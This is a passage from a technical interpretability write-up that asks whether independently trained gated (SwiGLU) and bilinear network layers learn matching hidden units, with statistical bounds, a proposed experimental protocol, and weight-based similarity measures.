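| 18 billion | 0.027 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 |

Only the two-branch column is relevant to whether the runs share units. Its values fall at every step, and the last is low, as would happen if the two runs were slowly acquiring the same units. But four independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would include one of 0.027 or less about 10% of the time, and nobody would have chosen beforehand to look for a steady fall. Zhu and colleagues interpret the values as broadly distributed. Later checkpoints of the same two runs would show whether the fall continues.

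### How much agreement the values allow

The following bound is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. Let $f$ be the fraction of a layer's units for which the gate and value matchings choose exactly the same partner. These units add nothing to the sum in the formula for $r$. For every other unit, the matchings choose two different partners, and because training leaves the units in random order, the squared difference between the partners' numbers averages $N(N+1)/6$. The sum is therefore about $(1-f)N^3/6$, which gives

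$$r\approx1-(1-f)=f .$$

For unrelated permutations, $r$ scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$, so agreement on a fraction $f$ puts a layer about $f\sqrt N$ standard deviations above chance. With 11,008 units and agreement on 1% of them, that is only 1.05, too little to notice in one layer. Pooling $L$ layers with equal weight multiplies it by $\sqrt L$:

$$z=f\sqrt{LN}=0.01\sqrt{32\times11{,}008}\approx5.9 .$$

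Chance would produce a value this high about once in a billion comparisons. Fisher's method is slightly less sensitive to a weak effect spread evenly over the layers, and would give about 5.5. It does better when the agreement is concentrated in a few layers. For example, it would give about 7 if 10% of the units agreed in one layer and the other 31 layers showed no agreement beyond chance.

If the two matchings agreed on 0.5% of units, the typical value for a pair would fall to about 0.003. An even spread between 0 and 1 therefore suggests that they agree on no more than a few tenths of a percent.

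By the same formula, if the low OLMo value of 0.027 reflected real agreement, the two matchings would coincide on about 0.3% of units, or 36 per layer in a model of this size. Two unrelated permutations coincide on one unit per layer on average. Counting the units where the matchings coincide at the 18-billion-token checkpoint would therefore show whether the agreement is real, without further training.

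### Layers refitted from new random weights

A null result means little unless the test can find shared units in layers that started from different weights. Fine-tuned models cannot show this because they start from the base model's weights, but another experiment by Zhu and colleagues can. They took Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced one gated layer at a time with a new layer twice as wide. They trained each new layer from random weights for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random Gaussian inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer in Llama 2.

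The test value was below $10^{-170}$ in 31 of the 32 layers. It was about $10^{-26}$ in layer 31, where the new layer had by far the largest error. The other 31 values imply correlations of very roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the layer and on how one counts the zeros that pad the narrower layer to the same width. By the formula above, the two matchings agreed on a similar fraction of units.

In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-2, whose layers have no gates. They fitted gated layers to its first MLP and to the first MLP of three other models, including a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model derived from it. Comparing the fitted layers for GPT-2 with those for each related model gave values between about $10^{-75}$ and $10^{-61}$. The comparison with the older OpenAI GPT, which is independent of GPT-2, gave 0.359.

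Gated layers that compute nearly the same function therefore tend to acquire many of the same units. This supports the earlier argument that the gate nonlinearity removes much of the freedom to choose different units. It also suggests that so few units match across independent models because their layers probably compute different functions, even after allowing for a rotation of the residual stream. The inference is tentative because Gaussian inputs test a layer in every direction. Text covers fewer directions, so layers with different units may more easily compute the same function on it.

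### Shared units that the test would miss

The bound applies to units that both matchings recognise, and there are several reasons why a shared unit might not be among them.

The largest known loss of sensitivity comes from the sign flips that SwiGLU permits, which should affect about half of the units that two independent runs share. Zhu and colleagues match values by signed cosine, which is $-1$ for a perfect counterpart with the opposite sign, so the correct partner gets the lowest possible score. If 1% of units were shared, this method would detect at most about 0.5%, and the pooled $z$ would fall from 5.9 to 3.0. Random signs may also help explain why the refitted layers did not agree more closely.

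Each matching also has to find the right partner among thousands of candidates. If each branch succeeds for a fraction $q$ of the shared units, independently of the other, both succeed for only a fraction $q^2$. The table combines this loss with the sign flips. It uses equal-weight pooling, so the figures are slightly optimistic for Fisher's method.

| Units truly shared | $z$ if $q=1$ | $z$ if $q=0.5$ | $z$ if $q=0.25$ |
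|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 59 | 14.8 | 3.7 |

The results are strong evidence against SwiGLU models sharing a fifth of their units at the same depth, unless the individual branches are very hard to match. They don't rule out sharing of a few percent, the proportion of universal neurons found in GPT-2. Many of those neurons passed with correlations not far above 0.5, so $q$ could well be low for their gated equivalents.

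A low $q$ is plausible because the branches can match less closely across runs than their product does. If a unit's gate is open on 1% of tokens, two runs might have nearly the same value signal on those tokens and unrelated value signals on the rest, where the closed gate makes the difference irrelevant. The products would then have a correlation close to 1, but the cosine between the value signals would be only about 0.01.

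In some units, the gate and value branches can also be swapped with little change in the activation. If the gate signal is 4 and the value signal is 3, the activation is $3\,\mathrm{SiLU}(4)\approx11.8$, and with the signals swapped it is $4\,\mathrm{SiLU}(3)\approx11.4$. Two units that only matter when both signals are strongly positive could therefore compute almost the same function with their branches reversed, and neither matching would pair them. Trained models do rely on large positive gate inputs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing SwiGLU's response to them worsened performance in language models of 9 and 30 million parameters.

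Another drawback is that the test computes cosines without subtracting each signal's mean. Two gate signals with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1 have a cosine of 0.5 even if their fluctuations are unrelated. Differences in the means can therefore affect the matching and hide real but moderate similarities.

Different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, may have distorted some of the Llama comparisons. If one model splits a word that the other keeps whole, the token positions after that word no longer match, and even perfect counterparts look unrelated. Tokenisation cannot have affected the OLMo pair, which differs only in initial weights and data order. The pooled test also compares each layer only with the layer at the same depth, so it misses a counterpart one layer away.

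The OLMo pair is limited instead by its short training. At 18 billion tokens, it had trained on about 2.6 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 290 for Llama 2 after two trillion tokens. In GPT-2, most universal neurons had appeared by a quarter of the way through training, but 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's total. None of these comparisons uses both identical data and fully trained models.

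### A protocol for a direct study

A direct study needs gated models that differ only in their initial weights, and small ones take little compute to train. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a SwiGLU variant with 5.5 million parameters from five initial-weight seeds while keeping the data seed fixed. The runs whose times it lists took about 27 minutes each. Perplexity across the five runs was $13.85\pm0.046$, so they performed about equally well. *ParGLU* (2026) trained SwiGLU models of 30, 75 and 152 million parameters from three seeds each. The only type of graphics card it lists is the RTX 5090, a consumer model. The largest models' final losses were between 2.957 and 2.970.

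Those last models had mixture-of-experts layers, whose experts can also be in a different order in each run, so a first study should use ordinary dense layers. It should also train on more tokens than *ParGLU*, whose runs used about 1.07 billion. A model with 30 million parameters would need about 8.6 billion tokens to match Llama 2's ratio of tokens to parameters.

1. Train five SwiGLU models with separate initial weights, the same tokeniser and the same data in the same order. Train five more with different data orders, and five GELU models with the same number of parameters for comparison. Save checkpoints each time the number of training tokens doubles.
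2. Run all the models on the same unseen text and record the gate signal, the value signal and the hidden activation of every unit. Subtract each signal's mean.
3. Match units by the absolute correlation of their hidden activations, first within the same layer and then across neighbouring layers. Choose partners on one half of the text and measure the correlations on the other half.
4. Repeat the two-branch test with absolute correlations for the values and signed ones for the gates. Also match gates with values, to find units whose branches have changed places. Count exact agreements instead of computing a Spearman correlation.
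5. Give each match the sign checks described earlier, and compare the output vectors after aligning the residual streams.
6. Match A to B, B to C and A to C, and record how many units return consistent partners.
7. Switch off both members of a matched pair, each in its own model, and test whether the predictions change on the same tokens and in the same way. Use randomly paired units with similar activity as a control.
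8. For units without a partner, test how well a weighted sum of the other run's units predicts them. Accurate predictions on unseen text would indicate subspace agreement.

Counting agreements in the fourth step makes the test far more sensitive. A layer has about one agreement by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a 32-layer model would have about 32, with a standard deviation of about 6. Sixty agreements would be about five standard deviations above chance, even though 60 units are only 0.02% of the total in a Llama-7B model.

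That calculation assumes that the two matchings are unrelated if the runs share no units, which may not be quite true. If a unit's gate and value vectors are similar, for instance, its two matchings may tend to choose the same partner. The study therefore needs a baseline that preserves such relationships. One way is to take the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the layer's inputs and a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, and replace every gate and value vector in one run by

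$$w'=\Sigma^{-1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}w,\qquad v'=\Sigma^{-1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}v .$$

Each baseline unit has random input directions but keeps the variance of both branches and the correlation between them. After restoring each branch's mean, the investigator can apply the gate and multiply the branches as usual. Because the baseline units are then also gated products, they are a fairer comparison than a rotated mixture of hidden activations.

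Two positive controls would show how much agreement the procedure can detect. A copy of one model with its units shuffled and half of its value signs flipped should match the original perfectly. A layer refitted from new random weights, using the model's own inputs instead of Gaussian ones, would show how closely units agree when two layers compute nearly the same function on text. If refitted layers shared 60% of their units and independent runs shared 3%, most of the disagreement between runs would come from differences in what the layers compute.

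For larger models, the fastest first step is to use existing checkpoints. Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides code that can run the two-branch test on a chosen pair of models, or on every pair of their MLP layers. An investigator would have to modify it to centre the signals, ignore the sign of the value cosines and report the number of agreements. Running the modified code on the two OLMo runs would show whether the value of 0.027 came from shared units or from chance.

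## Comparing bilinear layers across runs

The weights of a bilinear layer give its function as an explicit table of coefficients, so researchers can compare two runs without recording activations. Those who did this for small image classifiers found that separate runs learn similar functions. There is much less evidence on whether their hidden units also match.

### From weights to eigenvectors

For an output direction $u$, the layer reduces to the symmetric interaction matrix $Q_u$ defined earlier, a sum over hidden units weighted by $u\cdot p_i$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_j$ of length one with real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so the output in direction $u$ is

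$$u\cdot y=x^\top Q_u\,x=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

When the input overlaps with an eigenvector $e_j$, the output rises if the corresponding eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative. The sign of $e_j$ itself doesn't affect the output because the overlap is squared.

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are usually not the input vectors of any hidden unit. A single unit that computes $x_1x_2$ has input vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but its interaction matrix has eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$.

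In the classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, an embedding matrix $E$ turns the pixels $s$ into the input $x=Es$ of a bilinear layer, and an unembedding matrix supplies one output direction for each digit. Since $e_j\cdot(Es)=(E^\top e_j)\cdot s$, each eigenvector $e_j$ corresponds to an image, $E^\top e_j$. These images are defined over the same pixels in every run, so they can be compared even if the embeddings have different coordinates or sizes.

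### Agreement on handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained five single-layer MNIST models at each of several sizes. Within each size, they compared the runs' top eigenvectors, then their second, and so on, and averaged the similarities over the ten digits. The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, which generally rose with model size. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, they also used five initialisations per size, but looked for the best match to each positive eigenvector of a model with 300 dimensions.

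| Models compared | How eigenvectors are paired | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | by rank, top eigenvector | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 300 dimensions and 300 dimensions | by best match, top five or so | about 0.9 |
| 30 dimensions and 300 dimensions | by best match, top few | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Pairing by rank is stricter, since the same eigenvector must also be the most important in each run. An appendix to the later paper compares models of different sizes, mainly against models with 300 dimensions, and finds that models of similar size have mostly similar top eigenvectors.

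The few eigenvectors that are shared across runs also account for nearly all of the classification accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and Pearce and colleagues later reported a loss of about 0.01% from keeping only a handful. Accuracy after truncation was similar across model sizes, although narrower models tended to have lower rank before truncation.

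The cosines are harder to judge without a baseline. Two random vectors of 784 pixels typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but smooth images with most of their ink in the middle would have a higher cosine even if they came from unrelated models. The cosine between the top eigenvectors of different digits would be a fairer baseline. The models were also trained with weight decay and strong random noise added to the images. Unregularised runs have noisier eigenvectors, as described earlier, and would probably agree less.

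### Similar functions, not matching units

With the input coordinates fixed, $Q_u$ depends only on the layer's function and on $u$. If two runs compute the same function, the eigenvectors of $Q_u$ therefore agree, even if the hidden units differ. Layers A and B in the earlier example have identical interaction matrices for every output, although B's second unit matches neither unit of A.

In one experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier to answer "True" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "False" otherwise. The model's weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector measured similarity to that picture. Any run that solved the task this way would have the same eigenvector, because the task determines it.

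The digit classifiers' hidden units can also differ greatly between runs. Keeping ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits requires at most 100 squared units, and the models in *Weight-based Decomposition* had 300 hidden units. A layer could therefore compute the truncated function in infinitely many ways, and the eigenvectors contain no information about which one a given run produced.

Even as a comparison of functions, the method needs two corrections. The first is needed because networks that compute the same output can have different eigenvectors if their embeddings differ. Suppose the output is $2s_1^2+s_2^2$ for two pixels. If the embedding copies the pixels, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and the eigenvectors are the two pixels. If it multiplies the first pixel by $\sqrt2$, the interaction matrix for the same output is the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector. Taking the eigenvectors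 of $E^\top Q_uE$, which acts directly on pixels, removes this dependence on the embedding.

The second correction is for the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. Adding the same quadratic form to all ten scores changes no probability, so two runs could make identical predictions with different interaction matrices. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices from each one removes this ambiguity. Pearce and colleagues did something equivalent in the two-class task by decomposing the difference between the "True" and "False" outputs.

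### Output directions inside a transformer

The digit comparison works partly because the output for "3" means the same thing in every run. The outputs of a language model's last layer can also mean the same thing across runs, since the runs can share a vocabulary. For a one-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues used the unembedding vector for "swim" minus the average vector for several other verbs as the output direction.

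An inner layer has no such labels. Its output goes into the residual stream, which can differ between runs by a rotation, and later layers transform that output. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. Comparing two runs this way would require an autoencoder for each, and the investigator would have to match the autoencoders' features before comparing eigenvectors.

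Another option is to derive the output directions from the weights. Pearce and colleagues rearrange the symmetrised tensor into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of inputs, then take its singular value decomposition. In one MNIST model, the strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. These directions depend only on the layer's function in its given coordinates, so two runs with similar functions should give similar directions if the singular values are well separated.

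Comparing the input side still requires knowing the rotation between the two streams. Without it, one can compare eigenvalues, which do not change under rotation, but many different functions have the same eigenvalues.

### When eigenvalues are nearly equal

A single eigenvector can be unstable even if the function is not. Consider the interaction matrices of two runs that differ only slightly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0.01&0.98\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.01\\-0.01&0.98\end{pmatrix}.$$

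The two matrices differ by about 2% of their size, but their top eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart (cosine 0.71). In general, an off-diagonal entry $\varepsilon$ turns the eigenvectors by $\tfrac12\arctan(2\varepsilon/g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the diagonal entries. If the gap were 1, the same perturbation would turn them by about half a degree.

The remedy is to compare the subspaces spanned by groups of eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the eigenvectors in two such groups, the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces are the singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$, as for canonical correlations. In the example, both pairs of eigenvectors span the same plane, so both cosines are 1. For random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine is $k/d$. The images $E^\top e_j$ are generally not perpendicular,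 so they must be orthonormalized first. Each group should end at a clear gap in the eigenvalues.

When Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on digits shifted by up to seven pixels, several eigenvectors detected the same pattern in different places. These eigenvectors may well have similar eigenvalues, so two runs could mix them differently. Some of the disagreement between runs below the top eigenvector may therefore come from the choice of axes rather than from differences in the functions.

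### A similarity score for units and layers

Hidden units can also be compared from the weights alone. Let unit $i$ in one run have vectors $w$, $v$ and $p$, and let unit $i'$ in the other have $w'$, $v'$ and $p'$. The inner product of their symmetrised tensors is

$$s(i,i')=(p\cdot p')\;\tfrac12\big[(w\cdot w')(v\cdot v')+(w\cdot v')(v\cdot w')\big],$$

and dividing by $\sqrt{s(i,i)\,s(i',i')}$ gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It is 1 exactly when the units make the same contribution to the output up to a positive factor. No rescaling, permitted sign flip or swap of $w$ and $v$ affects it. In the earlier example with $w=(2,0)$, $v=(0,3)$ in run A and $w'=(0,-1)$, $v'=(-6,0)$ in run B, all three inner products are 18, so the similarity is 1 without any preparation. In a transformer, the investigator must still align the residual streams first.

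The score is closely related to matching by activations. If the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the score equals the correlation between the two units' activations times the cosine between their output vectors. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the corresponding score uses $w^\top\Sigma w'$ in place of $w\cdot w'$, and likewise for the other input products.

Adding $s(i,i')$ over all pairs of units gives the inner product of the two layers' functions, which can be normalised in the same way:

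$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{i'\in B}s(i,i')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in A}s(i,j)}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i',j'\in B}s(i',j')}} .$$

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use this construction in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* and prove that the similarity is 1 only if the functions are the same up to a positive factor. The similarity also takes little compute. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the symmetrised tensor has about 34 billion distinct entries, but the sum requires only tables of unit pairs, which have about 120 million entries each for layers of 11,000 units.

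The two scores differ for the function $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which can be written as a sum of squares along any pair of perpendicular axes. For example, one run could have units $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the other $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$.

| | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ | $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The four entries add up to 2. Each run's inner product with itself is also 2, since its two units are perpendicular, so the whole-layer similarity is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot2}=1$. The best similarity between single units is only 0.5, and every matching is equally good.

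The input vectors of the two runs span the same plane, but the hidden activations span different subspaces. Up to scale, the runs share only one weighted sum of activations, $x_1^2+x_2^2$. The remaining direction is $x_1^2-x_2^2$ in one run and $2x_1x_2$ in the other, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. CKA on the hidden activations would also be 0.5 for such inputs, even though the layers compute exactly the same function.

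In their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a variant that equals the average product of the two models' outputs on Gaussian inputs. It adds a term for the outputs' means, which would raise the unit similarities in the table from 0.5 to 0.67 and leave the whole-layer similarity at 1. The version without this term is better for matching units, because a shared mean is not evidence that two units match.

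A low whole-layer similarity is harder to interpret, because both versions count input directions that real data rarely use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present this as an advantage. They trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The weight-based score revealed the change this training made, while comparing the classifier's outputs on clean images before and after barely revealed it. But this sensitivity also means two independent runs could behave alike on every realistic image and still have only a modest similarity.

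### Evidence from later bilinear networks

No published study seems to have matched the hidden units of bilinear MLP layers across training seeds, although a small experiment in an appendix or blog post would be easy to miss. The closest results come from bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are products $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, like the hidden units of a bilinear layer. These autoencoders are trained to reconstruct all pairwise products of a model's activations, and their decoder is the transpose of their encoder.

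Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained bilinear autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B. When they trained the basic version with different seeds, the resulting functions had a similarity above 99%. The best one-to-one matching of latents between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties scored 0.5 to 0.6. An autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap, so the scores between autoencoders show more agreement than they would if a perfect match scored 1.

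*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a wider gap between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Agreement was 15% to 50% for individual latents, but above 90% for the whole subspace when the autoencoders had similar sparsity. If the penalty was the only difference, the autoencoders also shared their initial weights and were not independent runs. Sharing initial weights should make latents easier to match, which makes the low agreement between individual latents more notable.

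These results show that products of two linear functions can vary a lot between runs while the function they compute together hardly changes. The results are only suggestive for MLP layers, which have no sparsity penalty and do not have to reconstruct their input. Dooms and Gauderis argue that consistency of the whole function matters more than matching latents, because linear combinations of bilinear latents are still quadratic forms and can be analysed exactly. That is a good reason to describe a bilinear layer by its function, but it does not settle whether training favours particular units.

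Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mostly compare checkpoints of a single run, but one experiment compares runs from different seeds. They trained a second house-number classifier, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and took the difference between its tensors before and after it learned the 9. The first run's similarity to this difference fell when 9s were removed from its training data and recovered when they were restored. The two runs must therefore have learned similar functions for recognising a 9, though possibly with different units.

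For deep bilinear networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity one layer at a time, using each layer's result in the inner products for the next. They symmetrise each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole network would require its full tensor. As a result, the similarity can miss that two networks compute the same function. In the earlier pair of deep networks that both output $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$, one squares $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and the other computes $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2$. The quadratic form $x_1^2-x_2^2$ has an inner product of zero with both $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, so the layer-by-layer similarity for this output is 0 although the functions are identical.

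Depth can also make single units less meaningful. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) analysed a three-layer bilinear classifier of house numbers that appends a constant 1 to each layer's input. In the first two layers, interactions with this constant made up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices, so those layers were nearly linear. Units can mix more freely in a more linear layer without changing its output, so a failure to match them across runs would be weaker evidence that the layers compute different things.

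The missing experiment would take little compute for a single layer. Five MNIST classifiers, each with 300 hidden units, give ten pairs of runs, and each pair needs only a 300-by-300 table of unit similarities and one assignment problem. An investigator could map the input vectors to pixels, replace each output vector with its effect on the ten class scores, and then compare the matched similarities with the whole-layer similarity. Refitted layers could serve as a positive control, as in the protocol for gated layers.
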